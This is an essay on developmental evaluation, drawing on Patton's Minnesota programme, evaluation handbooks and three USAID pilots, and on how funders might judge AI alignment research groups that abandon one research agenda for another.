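# Developmental evaluation for alignment research organizations that change their agendas

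## Why research groups that change their agendas are hard to evaluate

In developmental evaluation, an evaluator works with a team to help develop something that is still changing, and gives rapid feedback, usually within days or weeks. The evaluator changes the measures as the work changes and does not hold the team to its original goals. Michael Quinn Patton's *Developmental Evaluation Defined and Positioned* (2010) traces the approach to a leadership programme in rural Minnesota whose staff kept changing it.

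AI alignment research groups work on a problem that nobody has solved, and when a line of research disappoints them, they sometimes drop it for another. A funder who paid for the old line then has to decide whether the group succeeded, and by what standard.

### What an alignment research group does

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than any that exist now. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, defines its scope a little more broadly, as technical work to prevent future systems "from having large unintended negative effects on the world". Researchers work at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, universities and nonprofits. Much of what they do is familiar computer science, such as training models, running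 experiments on them, proving theorems and writing papers. Arb Research estimates that more than a hundred people work full time on testing what models can do, but only one to ten on "heuristic explanations", an attempt to predict a neural network's rare, extreme behaviour from a mathematical account of its workings.

What seems urgent in AI safety changes as the technology changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries arrived at. They include safety tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to oversee other AI systems. The 2025 edition divided the field into three broad areas. A year later, the contributors added a fourth, society's resilience to AI failures and misuse,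 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

A research agenda is a group's stated set of problems and methods, with its reasons for thinking they will help make AI safe. In practice, the boundaries between agendas are unclear. Arb Research's reviewers counted about 70 agendas in 2025, and they concede in their *Methodology* that what unites an agenda may be similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Organisations can also share an agenda or pursue several at once. Each year the reviewers revise the list, splitting some entries, merging others, and moving inactive ones to a section called the Graveyard.

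Most agendas on the list come with a theory of change, an account of the steps by which a group expects its work to have its intended effect. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Its proponents bet that true claims are ultimately easier to argue for convincingly than false ones, which would let people get trustworthy work from systems they don't trust. This requires, among other things, that truth really has this advantage and that training produces debaters that use it. Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded in 2026, notes that debate is useless if the safe outcome exists in theory but practical training never reaches it. A theory of change could therefore fail at a single step even if every paper written under it is correct.

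A pivot is a decision to replace one research agenda with another, rather than improve work within the same agenda. A team researching debate improves its work if it rewrites the debate rules because dishonest debaters keep winning. It pivots if it concludes that no judge will ever be able to follow the arguments and starts studying the inside of neural networks instead. The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön made a similar distinction in 1978, which Patton takes up. In their terms, a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is cold does "single-loop" learning, and "double-loop" learning starts when someone questions the assumptions behind the setting. A pivot is double-loop learning because the group gives up its theory of change along with its experiments. Pivots can be large. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has gone from mathematical theory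 to engineering-heavy research and on to policy and communications.

### Two purposes of evaluation

Evaluators have long distinguished between formative and summative evaluation. Formative evaluation is meant to improve a programme and, in the original sense, to make it stable enough for a final test. Summative evaluation judges whether a programme worked overall and deserves further support. The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced both terms in the 1960s in a dispute with the psychologist Lee Cronbach. *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) recounts the dispute. Cronbach held that evaluation does most good while a school course can still be changed. Scriven replied that somebody also has to find out whether the finished course is any good, and that this work is not menial. The evaluator Robert Stake later illustrated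 the distinction with an example most textbooks use, in which tasting the soup is formative when the cook does it and summative when the guests do.

Formative and summative evaluation differ in purpose. The same test results can help a team improve its work in March and help a board decide on the team's budget in June. Scriven even wanted good formative evaluation to give staff an "early-warning summative", a preview of the final judgment while they could still act on it.

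A programme has to stay the same during a summative test so that the evaluator can attribute results to it. The evaluator measures some outcome, compares it with what would have happened otherwise, and credits the difference to the programme. If a training course changes completely after its first year, an average over two years of trainees describes neither version, and a board that wants to copy the course does not know which version to copy. So, in the standard sequence that Patton describes, the staff finish their improvements before the test and make no more while it runs.

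Conventional evaluators usually fix the criteria for success as well. They write down targets in advance, often SMART ones (specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-bound), and compare the results with them at the end. This prevents anyone from changing the targets to suit the results. When a group pivots, however, its work is no longer what the funder agreed to test, and the targets refer to something the group has stopped doing.

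Scriven thought an evaluator should ask how good a course is, which is different from asking how well it meets its goals. A funder could try to get around a research group's changing goals in the same way, by ignoring them. This works tolerably well for a reading course, because the evaluator can check whether the pupils can read at the end of the year, but an alignment group hopes to affect AI systems that mostly do not exist yet. Other research organisations have a milder form of this problem. Rethink Priorities (2025), which tries to have influence through other organisations, reports mainly what it produced and the immediate effects, explaining that its ultimate impact can be complex to measure.

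### A group that moves from A to B

In a hypothetical case, a funder gives five researchers a two-year grant for agenda A, a method for erasing knowledge about biological weapons from AI models that anyone can download. The proposal sets a clear target of erasing that knowledge from three models by month 24, so thoroughly that retraining cannot bring it back.

In month 10 the researchers find that a few hours of retraining restores the knowledge in all three models, whichever version of the method they try. They abandon A and move to agenda B, which is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. The move seems reasonable. Casper and Mindermann list both approaches among priorities for downloadable models and describe filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

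At month 24 the funder must judge whether the group succeeded in order to decide whether to give it more money. By the standard of the original proposal, the group failed, because it promised three models and delivered none. But it would have been judged the same if it had spent another 14 months on a method it knew didn't work. A group that expects to be judged this way has a reason to keep working on A, or to look for a weaker retraining test that A can pass.

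Suppose the funder sees this and lets the group rewrite its goals in month 11. The researchers then choose goals knowing roughly what B can deliver. They can safely promise to "release one filtered model and a paper" if the model is already half trained. If B collapses in month 20, they can rewrite the goals again. The group can always avoid missing its goals this way, so the funder can't judge the group's work by whether it met them.

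Waiting to see whether B works does not help much either, because alignment agendas are long shots. Resolution describes its research portfolio as a set of bets "all of which could fail". Suppose, for illustration, that a strong group's agenda succeeds one time in five and a weak group's one time in ten, and that the funder initially thinks the group is equally likely to be strong or weak. After one failed agenda, the probability that the group is strong falls from 50 per cent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or about 47 per cent. A success would raise it to 67 per cent, but successes are rare by assumption and may take years to recognise.

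"Failure" is also ambiguous in this field. Resolution's research goals include demonstrating obstacles that show alignment is difficult, as well as trying to overcome them. By that standard, the invented group's discovery in month 10 could be the most valuable thing it did with the grant, provided the retraining experiment was sound and the group published it.

A funder might therefore prefer to judge the papers one by one. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, has set out to do this for groups with more than about $300,000 in funding from donors in the effective altruism movement. It covers quantitative social science, not alignment, and it tells readers not to take its reviews as evaluations of the organisations themselves. That caution seems right, because a reviewer who reads the invented group's paper on retraining can judge whether the experiment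 was well done but cannot tell that a cheap version was possible in month 3, or that the group put it off because everyone liked A.

The funder still lacks information about how the group decided to switch. A second group might also leave A for B in month 10, but because its lead researcher is bored and other funders have begun to pay for B. Its final report could contain the same paragraph about lessons learned. To tell the two groups apart, the funder would need to know what each believed in month 9 and what evidence changed its mind, and memories of that are unreliable a year later.

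The problem is no longer limited to groups of five people. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. Its founders say that its research areas are not fixed and will depend on which research directors join. No funder could write sensible two-year targets for such an organisation, but few would want to give that much money without any.

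### What an evaluator in the room might change

An embedded evaluator works within the team, attends its meetings and has access to its decisions as they are made. In the invented case, the evaluator could have asked the researchers in month 3 what result would persuade them to give up A, and written down the answer. In month 10, the evaluator would have seen the retraining results when the group did. A good formative evaluator might have done some of this too. The two roles differ after month 10, when there is no longer an A to improve and the group needs help deciding what to do instead.

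Developmental evaluation gives up the independence that makes a conventional evaluator credible. Patton wants the evaluator to be a member of the team and to support its values and vision. An evaluator in that position is badly placed to tell a funder that the team has failed, and Patton does not ask for such a final judgment. He also warns that the approach has a "small and demanding" niche and will not work where conditions and relationships are wrong.

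Web searches up to December 2026 found no published developmental evaluation of an alignment research group, though some group may have used one privately. The closest example is Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, commissioned by the organisers of that training programme. It used survey data and tracked former participants, and estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of them plausibly become AI safety researchers. That estimate is useful, but it comes from a one-time assessment of a training programme and does not help a research group choose between agendas. For now, any claim that developmental evaluation suits alignment groups is an inference from its use in other fields and from the record of alignment groups that changed direction without it.

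Cases from such different settings are comparable only if one puts the same questions to each:

1. What changed, and on what evidence? A new experiment within the old agenda is not a pivot, and a pivot may follow a failed experiment, a change in the outside world or a change of staff.
2. How long did the change take after the evidence appeared? Delay wastes money, but a group that drops an agenda at the first bad result may be throwing away something that needed another six months.
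3. What could an outsider see? A funder who reads only the published papers may learn of a pivot long after it happened, and may never learn which options the group rejected.
4. What did an embedded evaluator add, or what might one have added or harmed? Where there was no evaluator the answer is conjecture, and it has to allow for the possibility that researchers speak less freely about a failing agenda when somebody in the room is taking notes.

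## The Minnesota leadership programme where the approach began

Patton first improvised developmental evaluation for a client who did not want the usual kind. The client ran a leadership programme for small rural communities throughout Minnesota. Patton had a standard five-year contract to evaluate it, with two and a half years of formative evaluation followed by two and a half years of summative evaluation.

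The first half went well. The staff widened recruitment, adjusted activities in response to participants' comments, added to the curriculum and, after interviewing graduates, began supporting them once the course ended. Then, at a team meeting in February, Patton told the staff that the summative half was about to begin and they had to stop making changes.

The staff objected that rural Minnesota would not stay the same for two years. Immigrants were moving in, the internet was arriving, and small towns were becoming parts of regional networks. The staff also wanted to recruit more young people and adapt the course for Native Americans. When Patton asked the director when he would like the summative evaluation, the director said "Never" if it meant standardising the programme. The director then asked whether evaluators had anything to offer besides formative and summative evaluation. Patton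 admits that, at the time, they did not. He made up the term "developmental evaluation" on the spot, and when the director asked what it was, Patton could only say that it's where you "keep developing".

Patton and two colleagues joined the programme's design team, which included a sociologist, psychologists, adult educators and a philanthropic funder. They stayed for more than six years and changed the evaluation's design every year. They used surveys, focus groups, field observation, cost analyses and case studies of people and communities, and they trained participants to evaluate work in their own towns. Meanwhile, the staff gave the programme a more regional focus because many rural communities were in decline. They also looked for ways to connect successive groups of graduates from the same place. The evaluators never did a summative evaluation or wrote a final report.

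The foundation's board still had to decide periodically whether to continue funding the programme, drawing on the evaluators' record of what the staff had changed and the results. Sometimes it approved a major change of direction and raised the funding to match. According to Patton, the board judged that the staff's continuing adaptation of the programme was working, rather than any fixed version of it.

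So a funder can make decisions without a summative evaluation. It is harder to tell whether this board made good ones, because the account is Patton's own and he gives no figures on whether graduates became better leaders. A funder also sat on the design team. If that person spoke to the board, the board knew more than it could have learned from a written record, and a foundation with forty research grants cannot put somebody on every team. Unlike alignment research, the course also kept receiving new groups of trainees, so the staff could soon see how a change had gone.

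The term took some years to acquire its present meaning. Patton published his first article on the subject in 1994 and gave a talk that November hosted by the Harvard Family Research Project, which reported that other people called the same thing "empowerment" or "participatory" evaluation. The main idea then was that the evaluator should facilitate instead of judge, and that staff should help set the criteria. Patton described directors of family support programmes who chose their own outcomes, collected the data and were harder on themselves than an outside evaluator would have been. Such self-criticism would be welcome in a research group, but this is one anecdote from the approach's inventor, and the directors were deciding how to develop their programmes, not whether to abandon them.

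### What the evaluator does

People who teach the approach often get asked for the steps. In their handbook, *A Developmental Evaluation Companion*, the practising evaluators Gamble, McKegg and Cabaj (2021) decline to give any, arguing that a situation settled enough for a standard method would no longer be developmental. Their case studies and Patton's do share a rough sequence, although evaluators move back and forth within it.

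The evaluator first joins the team, either as an existing member of staff or as an outside consultant. Both arrangements have drawbacks. *Developmental Evaluation* (Cabaj, 2011), a thesis on the experience of 18 early users of the approach, describes a Canadian training group in which internal evaluators found it hard not to become ordinary team members. Outside evaluators complained that they missed impromptu discussions when they were off site. Several people in the group ended up taking minutes, chairing meetings or even arguing for a particular programme design.

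Next, before anyone chooses a method, the evaluator helps the team decide what it needs to find out. The evaluator writes down how the team understands its problem, what results it expects and how it would recognise success, and tries to bring out unstated assumptions. In a fast-moving project the questions may be as simple as "What? So what? Now what?" The team asks what has changed, what the change means for its view of the problem, and what to do about it.

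Patton recommends no particular method for answering the questions. An evaluator can run a randomised trial if there is time. Cabaj recounts Patton's example of Barack Obama's presidential campaign, which tested messages in online experiments and then spread the most promising ones across the country. More often, evaluators settle for what the team can manage. In 2012 Cabaj worked with a Canadian initiative that helped skilled immigrants find work in the professions they had trained for. The group picked three established methods for measuring changes in employers' behaviour, but lacked the money and expertise to carry out even one properly. Instead, the staff used a simple annual interview that borrowed ideas from all three, followed by a structured review at which the group had to decide what to do. Because of the results, the group decided to approach employers in other sectors.

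Gamble and colleagues concede that evidence gathered like this can be poor, and they advise evaluators to slow down for high-stakes decisions. Dropping a research agenda is probably one of these. A quick experiment may be enough evidence for choosing the next week's work, but not for abandoning an agenda after two years.

The evaluator reports findings within days or weeks, but speed alone does not make an evaluation developmental. Patton gives the example of police who use fresh crime figures to move patrols between neighbourhoods, which is fast but doesn't change how they work. An evaluation would be developmental if it helped the police build a new task force after the figures showed that a national gang was moving in, and keep changing the task force as the gang responded.

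Rapid feedback takes a lot of staff time. Between 2016 and 2019 the consultant Brenna Atnikov worked on a project to help five American colleges set up emergency aid for students, many of whom drop out over an unexpected bill. After every contact with a college, team members answered four questions in a shared spreadsheet: what had happened, what they had learned, why it mattered and what to do now. Atnikov looked for patterns in the answers and built monthly calls around them. Early on, colleagues often asked why they had a six-hour meeting in their calendars.

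The evaluator also records how the work changes. Gamble and colleagues want this record to include each major change in a project's aims, design and expected results, with the reasons and the evidence. A decision log is a dated record of what a team decided, on what evidence, and what it expected to happen. World Savvy, an American education nonprofit, had its evaluator reconstruct the major decisions of its first ten years, and the document helped new staff understand how the organisation had got where it was. For a funder, a log written at the time is more useful than a reconstruction, because the team writes it before anyone knows which decisions will look like mistakes.

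Finally, the evaluator revises the evaluation itself, dropping survey questions that no longer matter and adding new ones. This makes it hard to write a contract. Kate McKegg, who co-wrote the handbook, once won a three-year evaluation, but the funder kept asking for more detail about activities and costs in all three years. McKegg suggested that it might be best to walk away, then proposed three-month contracts with a review at the end of each. After three rounds the funder felt comfortable, and the contracts have since grown to 18 months.

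### Eight principles and five purposes

Since there are no fixed steps, evaluators need another way to tell whether an evaluation is developmental. Patton (2016) lists eight principles for this in *State of the Art and Practice of Developmental Evaluation*. The table lists each principle with an example of what it might mean for an alignment group. The examples are inferences, since Patton did not have such groups in mind.

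| Principle | What the evaluator does | In a group that may drop its agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental purpose | Helps the team develop something, and tracks what follows from each change | Asks which agenda to pursue as well as how to improve the present one |
| Evaluation rigour | Questions assumptions and ties conclusions to evidence | Checks whether a failed experiment was a fair test |
| Utilisation focus | Designs the evaluation for particular people who will use it | Times findings for the meeting where leaders choose the next experiments |
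| Innovation niche | Works where people are trying something new | Leaves routine safety testing to ordinary monitoring |
| Complexity perspective | Expects effects that nobody could predict | Watches for outside results that change the agenda's value |
| Systems thinking | Looks at relationships, viewpoints and where the team draws the boundaries of its problem | Asks whether AI developers would use the method if it worked |
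| Co-creation | Develops the work and the evaluation together with the team | Agrees with the researchers on what would count as bad news |
| Timely feedback | Reports while the team can still act | Discusses a failed test that week, not in the final report |

Patton compiled the list of principles from case studies whose authors had not seen it. He writes that a developmental evaluation must apply every principle to some extent, but that the extent depends on the context. This makes the list a weak test, because an evaluator can claim to have been rigorous "to some extent" and an outsider has no threshold to check the claim against. One experienced practitioner told Patton that most people who say they are doing developmental evaluation aren't.

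Patton's 2010 book also sets out five purposes that the approach can serve:

1. Ongoing development, in which staff keep adapting a programme to changing conditions, as in Minnesota.
2. Adapting general principles that have worked elsewhere to a new setting.
3. Developing a rapid response to a crisis or sudden major change, such as a natural disaster or a financial meltdown.
4. Preformative development, in which a team turns an early idea into something definite enough for formative and then summative evaluation.
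5. Supporting major changes to whole systems, including the changes an innovation needs when people extend it to new places or a larger scale.

Preformative development seems the closest match for an alignment group. A team with a new idea for, say, detecting deception in AI models can't put its method through a final test until it has worked out what the method is. After that, other people can test it in the ordinary way. An alignment group that took on a developmental evaluator would therefore be asking only to postpone summative judgment, whereas the Minnesota staff asked for and got what was more or less a permanent exemption from it.

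A funder would want to know when that exemption ends. Cabaj reports five signs that Patton gave him in conversation. First, the team feels it is time to stop generating options and commit to the best one. Second, it has something definite enough to carry out, test and improve. Third, it can state the questions a final evaluation should answer. Fourth, the important people want to take the work further. Fifth, there is money for a proper formative evaluation and a commitment to a summative one. An outsider can check most of these, though perhaps not the first, and a group that shows none of them after several years should have to explain why.

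### Questioning the assumptions

The evaluator is supposed to add double-loop learning to a team that already corrects its own mistakes, which is single-loop learning. Patton illustrates the difference with a story from the surgeon Atul Gawande, who visited the Walter Reed military hospital early in the Iraq War. Doctors there were having considerable success in saving soldiers from blindness. Only trying to get better at treating the injuries would have been single-loop learning. The doctors moved to double-loop learning when they asked why so many soldiers had severe eye injuries. Their patients told them that soldiers were not wearing their protective goggles because they thought them ugly. The doctors recommended better-looking eyewear, more soldiers wore it, and the injury rate fell immediately.

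The invented alignment group in the previous section faced a similar choice. It could keep looking for a version of its method that erased dangerous knowledge more thoroughly, or ask why the model should learn that knowledge at all. That question leads to filtering the training data, which was agenda B.

At Walter Reed, however, the doctors asked the deeper question themselves, and Patton mentions no evaluator. Clever alignment researchers might do the same, so the case for an evaluator depends on there being groups that don't. Patton observes that leaders with a vision tend to surround themselves with believers and often avoid criticism early on, while they are recruiting allies. New research agendas need recruits too, and the people who join one are plausibly those least inclined to doubt it.

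Patton cites a study by the management scholars Kathleen Sutcliffe and Klaus Weber, who found that how senior executives interpret their business environment matters more for performance than the accuracy of their data. He concludes that better measurement adds little unless people can think critically about the results. His conclusion may be right for a company choosing a market, but alignment research groups should not go as far, because a faulty measurement can make a useless safety method look sound to everyone, however well they reason about it.

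### What else a team could call it

When Patton first explained his problem, the Minnesota director suggested they just keep doing formative evaluation. Some evaluators still think this is what they did. Patton distinguishes making a programme better from making it different. Teachers who refine a classroom course are improving it, but if they move it online, they have to rethink the content, the teaching and what counts as success.

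Critics have told Patton that this is only a matter of degree. The 18 practitioners whom Cabaj interviewed all saw a clear difference between developmental and summative evaluation, but they were less sure how developmental evaluation differs from formative. Some said formative evaluation starts from a programme that people have already worked out, others said it aims at a fixed design, and three were not convinced that the difference deserved a separate name. An evaluator who helps a research group with both improvements and pivots can probably ignore the question, but a funder has to know whether the targets it agreed to still apply.

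Monitoring is easier to distinguish from developmental evaluation. It tracks indicators chosen in advance, usually from quarter to quarter, which for a research group might be papers published or money spent. Patton considers such indicators "fairly useless" for noticing unexpected developments, though a sudden change in one can prompt an evaluator to find out why. Action research often uses the same methods as developmental evaluation, but its usual purpose is to solve a particular problem, such as why patients miss their follow-up appointments. Organisational development deals with how well an organisation runs, including its communication, workflow and staff skills. At first Patton did not much mind when people said that developmental evaluation was really organisational development. Cabaj quotes him answering in 1999 that he "won't quarrel with that", since his clients regarded him as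 an evaluator and paid him as one. He later became more insistent that developmental evaluation is evaluation.

Nathaniel Foote, an organisational consultant and scholar, places developmental evaluation on a spectrum between third-party evaluation and consulting. Third-party evaluation tells an outsider, typically a funder or policymaker, whether a well-defined programme works regardless of who runs it. Consulting deals only with what the client should do next. Foote reserves the middle for cases where people are trying to change a complex system they are part of. In these cases, he argues, nobody can separate the programme from the people who run it. The evaluator's job is to help them state, test and revise their picture of the system, a process Foote calls "dynamic reframing".

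A funder of alignment research usually wants to know both whether an agenda is sound, whoever pursues it, and whether this particular group chooses well. Foote's argument that the two are inseparable is convincing for a leadership programme but less so for research, because other people can rerun an experiment or check a proof without knowing who produced it. His argument fits the decision to give up an agenda better, since that depends on what the group is good at and what it has noticed. This suggests having outside reviewers judge the results while an embedded evaluator concentrates on the decisions.

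### When the approach is appropriate

For a 2014 workshop in Cameroon, McKegg and Patton listed the conditions that suit developmental evaluation and those that don't, and Patton reprints the list. The approach suits volatile situations with no known solution, several possible ways forward and outcomes that nobody can predict. It does not suit situations where people won't give it their time, important stakeholders need a high level of certainty, the organisation cannot adapt, key people are unwilling to risk failure or hear bad news, or managers, staff and evaluators get on badly.

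Patton adds ten signs that an organisation is ready for developmental evaluation. It should be committed to innovation and to learning as it goes, take real risks, tolerate ambiguity, be flexible, pay attention to its context and culture, and understand the basics of systems and complexity. Its leaders and its funder should understand the approach, and everyone should be prepared to stay with it for a long time.

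An alignment group meets the conditions about the problem almost perfectly, but whether it meets the conditions about people varies from group to group. A founder whose reputation rests on an agenda may not want to hear that it is failing. A team of five can change its experiments within a week, but it may not be free to change its agenda if its grant pays only for that agenda. Gamble and colleagues ask whether a team has both the will and the authority to change course. They treat knowledge of the subject as an advantage for the evaluator, particularly at later stages, and note that an outsider can bring a fresh view. In alignment research, subject knowledge looks closer to a requirement, because an evaluator who cannot tell whether an experiment was sound cannot credibly challenge the people who ran it.

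One of the handbook's cases is Grassland 2.0, a university-based research project on how grazing land could make American farming more profitable and less polluting. In projects of this size, researchers often split into sub-projects and stop talking to one another. The evaluator, Courtney Bolinson, spent seven months helping the group agree on shared principles. Many busy participants came to a meeting or two and then dropped out, so Bolinson had to keep bringing newcomers up to date. The group agreed on its principles and planned to track how well it followed them in the second year. This shows that researchers will work with a developmental evaluator, at least for a while, but the account includes no failed experiment or abandoned line of research.

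Gamble and colleagues warn that conditions are usually imperfect and that groups tend to overestimate their readiness. At a training session in 2006, the person responsible for evaluation at a well-known social development organisation said that it was innovative but did not have "an evaluative bone in our body". The organisation sensibly did not go ahead. For groups that are closer to ready, the handbook suggests starting small, or "flying under the radar", where the evaluator sends the funder and the board their routine reports while developing separate internal ones. That may protect a fragile process, but a funder who hears that a group has a developmental evaluator should ask whether it is receiving the routine reports or the internal ones.

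### An excuse for not planning

The most obvious way to abuse the approach is to use it as a reason not to plan. Patton acknowledges that "We'll just make it up as we go along" becomes a convenient way for staff to resist working out a theory of change or an evaluation design. He advises distinguishing situations where people know enough to plan in the traditional way from those where the problem is complex enough to require learning by doing.

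That is sound advice, but it leaves open who makes the distinction. A team that dislikes targets has an incentive to call its problem complex, and an embedded evaluator may be reluctant to disagree. In alignment research, nearly everyone can truthfully say that the overall problem is unsolved. But a group that cannot predict which agenda will succeed can still plan next month's experiment, cap its spending on it, and write a stopping rule, which is a result specified in advance that would lead the group to abandon that line of work.

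Cabaj says the evaluator's job also includes pointing out when nothing is being developed, or when what is being developed has very weak effects. Patton made this point about a Canadian network for social innovation whose members had failed to create joint projects after several years. Unless the evaluator says so plainly, a group could hold reflective meetings indefinitely and call them progress.

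Some funders also misuse the label, asking for developmental evaluation without knowing what it involves, then demanding conventional products and a summative report halfway through. Patton calls this "bait and switch" and tells evaluators to keep explaining the approach. But such a funder may have discovered that it needs to judge whether the group succeeded in order to make a funding decision. Patton's account of accountability doesn't include such a judgment. He holds that innovators answer above all to their own values, and that funders must accept learning as a form of accountability. The Blandin Foundation in Minnesota takes a broader view, counting proper management and results as well as learning. Pilots at the US Agency for International Development offer better evidence than Patton's anecdotes on whether the feedback changes what organisations do.

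Evaluators do reach what Gamble and colleagues call "summative moments", such as a decision after one year on whether to pay for the next phase. The United Way in Toronto, a charity, prepared for such judgments while it was building a network of people who work on youth education. Jamie Gamble was its developmental evaluator from 2009 to 2014, and met the core team every three to four months to review what was happening and revise the theory of change. The charity also had a panel of four independent experts, from fields including economics and community development, who assessed the network's value. Gamble found the panel a very effective way to explain that value to the board.

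## Three trials at the US Agency for International Development

Between 2016 and 2019, three evaluators joined programmes at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the US government's main foreign-aid agency, to test whether developmental evaluation could work in a large bureaucracy. A consortium called DEPA-MERL ran the pilots. Two of its members, the consultancy Social Impact and the peacebuilding organisation Search for Common Ground, hired and supported the evaluators. The third, the William Davidson Institute at the University of Michigan, studied the pilots and reported the combined results in the consortium's *Advancing the Use of Developmental Evaluation* (2020).

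Each pilot had one full-time evaluator and an administrator who dealt with USAID and gave technical help. The evaluators began by reading about the programme, meeting the staff and holding a workshop to explain the approach and agree on questions.

### A Cambodian network and an innovation hub

The first evaluator joined Family Care First, a network of nearly 60 organisations that wanted more Cambodian children to live in safe family care. From November 2016 to March 2018 he worked in a partner's office in Phnom Penh. He sat in on meetings, interviewed and surveyed members, and kept a log of what he noticed. One of his reports drew on 14 interviews and about 235 hours of meetings, events and phone calls.

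Two organisations led the network. The evaluator recorded that one of them, the "backbone organisation", repeatedly made decisions alone, and he found that it lacked the technical skills for its role. He surveyed members about how the network was performing and drafted a new structure. The DEPA-MERL consortium's *A Study of the Family Care First in Cambodia Developmental Evaluation* (2018) reports that USAID used this evidence when it cut the backbone organisation's responsibilities. The evaluator also found that the network made too little use of reliable data, and the other lead organisation responded by hiring a knowledge-sharing specialist.

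Family Care First also reconsidered how it applied "collective impact", an approach in which many organisations pursue a shared goal under a coordinating body. This was closer to a pivot than the change of roles, because the network was questioning its theory of change.

Members already knew about some of the problems the evaluator raised. He added a written record, some evidence and a route to people with the authority to act. One participant said the evaluation made a necessary change happen sooner through the "greasing of wheels". This could matter in a research group where several people privately suspect that an agenda is failing but nobody wants to bring it up.

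The second evaluator worked from March 2017 to December 2018 at the US Global Development Lab, USAID's innovation hub in Washington. The hub wanted to know how the innovations it promoted could stay in use over the long term. According to USAID Learning Lab's *Developmental Evaluation Pilot*, the evaluation covered seven teams. The evaluator met participants every week, ran focus groups, wrote case studies and mapped the teams' partners. One team, which promoted digital tools in a US food-security programme, revised its exit plan so that its work would continue after the team dissolved.

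The evaluators sometimes presented findings in an "options memo", which summarised the evidence and described several possible changes, the resources each would need and its likely consequences. A research group could easily use this format when deciding whether to change its agenda. The memo would also leave a record of the options the group rejected.

### Working backwards from what changed

The researchers used outcome harvesting, which involves collecting observed changes first and then working backwards to investigate what contributed to them. Nobody has to predict the changes, so the method can still be used when a group drops its original goals.

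Each month the evaluators logged new developments, and the researchers interviewed them about the most important ones. The researchers used these interviews to write a short description of each outcome, stating what had changed, why it mattered and what the evaluation had contributed. At the end they showed some of the descriptions to other participants and asked whether the descriptions were accurate and what else might have caused the changes.

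The researchers harvested 39 outcomes from the two pilots and sorted them into three stages of the evaluator's work. The evaluation "captured" a lesson when the evaluator recorded it, "promoted" it when the evaluator shared it, and "enabled" its use when people acted on it. The table counts each outcome once, at the furthest stage it reached.

| Pilot | Captured | Promoted | Enabled use | Total |
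|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodian network | 3 | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| Innovation hub | 3 | 5 | 14 | 22 |
| Both | 6 | 8 | 25 | 39 |

By this count, people used the evaluators' findings in 64 per cent of cases. The most common benefit, seen in 14 of the 39 outcomes, was smoother operations, such as a new procedure or clearer branding rules. The researchers classed 28 outcomes as good for the programme in the short term, two as bad and nine as both, partly because useful changes could take a lot of work.

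The count is weaker evidence than it looks. The list of outcomes came largely from the evaluators' logs and interviews, and evaluators are likely to remember times when people listened to them. The researchers also stretched the definition of an outcome to include things the evaluators had produced. For example, one of the 17 outcomes in Cambodia is the evaluator's report to the partners.

In Cambodia the researchers checked 11 of the 17 outcomes with eight participants, who fully confirmed six and partly confirmed five, including USAID's decision to cut the backbone organisation's role. The researchers had to reword some descriptions, in one case to make clear that the evaluation was only one of several causes. They treated the six unchecked outcomes, including the rethink of collective impact, as indirectly confirmed because they were connected to the others. This is too generous, because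 a participant can confirm that the evaluator ran a survey without knowing whether the survey influenced a later decision.

The study also had no comparison group, as the researchers acknowledge. USAID might have cut the backbone organisation's role anyway, perhaps a few months later. None of the 17 Cambodian outcomes concerns whether more children ended up living in families. The study can suggest that an embedded evaluator influences how an organisation runs, but a funder of alignment research would also want to know whether the research gets better.

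Outcome harvesting has another weakness for judging pivots because it starts from things that changed. In the invented case from the first section, a harvest would record that the group abandoned agenda A in month 10. It would probably miss that the group could have run a version of the decisive experiment with few resources in month 3 but didn't.

### Why the third pilot stalled

The third evaluator started in December 2018 at USAID's Bureau for Food Security, which was about to become a new bureau in an agency-wide reorganisation. USAID Learning Lab's *Developmental Evaluation Attempted Pilot* explains that the bureau wanted to learn how well its units recorded what they had learned, and to use the findings to design the new bureau. This seemed a good case for developmental evaluation, and senior leaders supported it.

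*Developmental Evaluation in Theory versus Practice* (Esper, Fatehi and Baylor, 2021) gives several reasons why the pilot never got past its start-up phase. The bureau and the consortium never agreed on the scope of the work, and nobody formally decided which team the evaluator should join. A government shutdown in early 2019 interrupted the pilot, and then all the staff had to work from home during office renovations. Many people left, including leaders, and those who stayed had other priorities.

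The staff came to see the evaluator as an "extra set of hands" for one-off tasks. They were unable or unwilling to talk openly about their programme, and often dealt with her by email. Nobody involved had the authority to act on what she found. Esper and colleagues rated all three pilots against Patton's eight principles, and the third did not fully meet any of them. That pilot ended in September 2019, after nine months.

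The shutdown was bad luck, but a funder can require an agreed scope and a team to join before an evaluator starts. Checking that people are enthusiastic is not enough. The consortium had assessed several possible sites for interest and readiness, and this was one of only three to reach the start-up phase, but its strong initial support collapsed. Esper and colleagues recommend monitoring support throughout and ending the evaluation early if it falls too far.

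The failure also complicates Patton's claim that the approach suits volatile situations. He told a consortium event in 2019 that developmental evaluation needs "a coherent organizational context", and the researchers concluded that a programme can have too much ambiguity. An alignment group changing its agenda may resemble the food bureau, with no settled plan, people leaving and nobody sure who will work on what. If so, the evaluator should join while the old agenda is still running, because once the group is in crisis there may be no stable team to join. This inference rests on a single failure, but waiting for a crisis has no obvious advantage.

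Support was fragile in the successful pilots too. When the Cambodian evaluator reported bad news, people at the organisations concerned began to share less data with him. The backbone organisation copied him into only some of its less important emails. More than once across the pilots, a few participants responded to a negative finding by trying to discredit the evaluator. The researchers attributed this partly to a fear that the evaluation was really meant to hold people to account.

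The evaluators made mistakes of their own. At the opening workshop in Cambodia, participants voted on the evaluation's priorities in front of one another, and junior staff felt uncomfortable voting differently from their bosses. In a research group, a show of hands on whether to keep the founder's agenda would probably cause the same problem. USAID, as the funder, also sometimes wanted to see the Cambodian findings before the participants did, which delayed the feedback.

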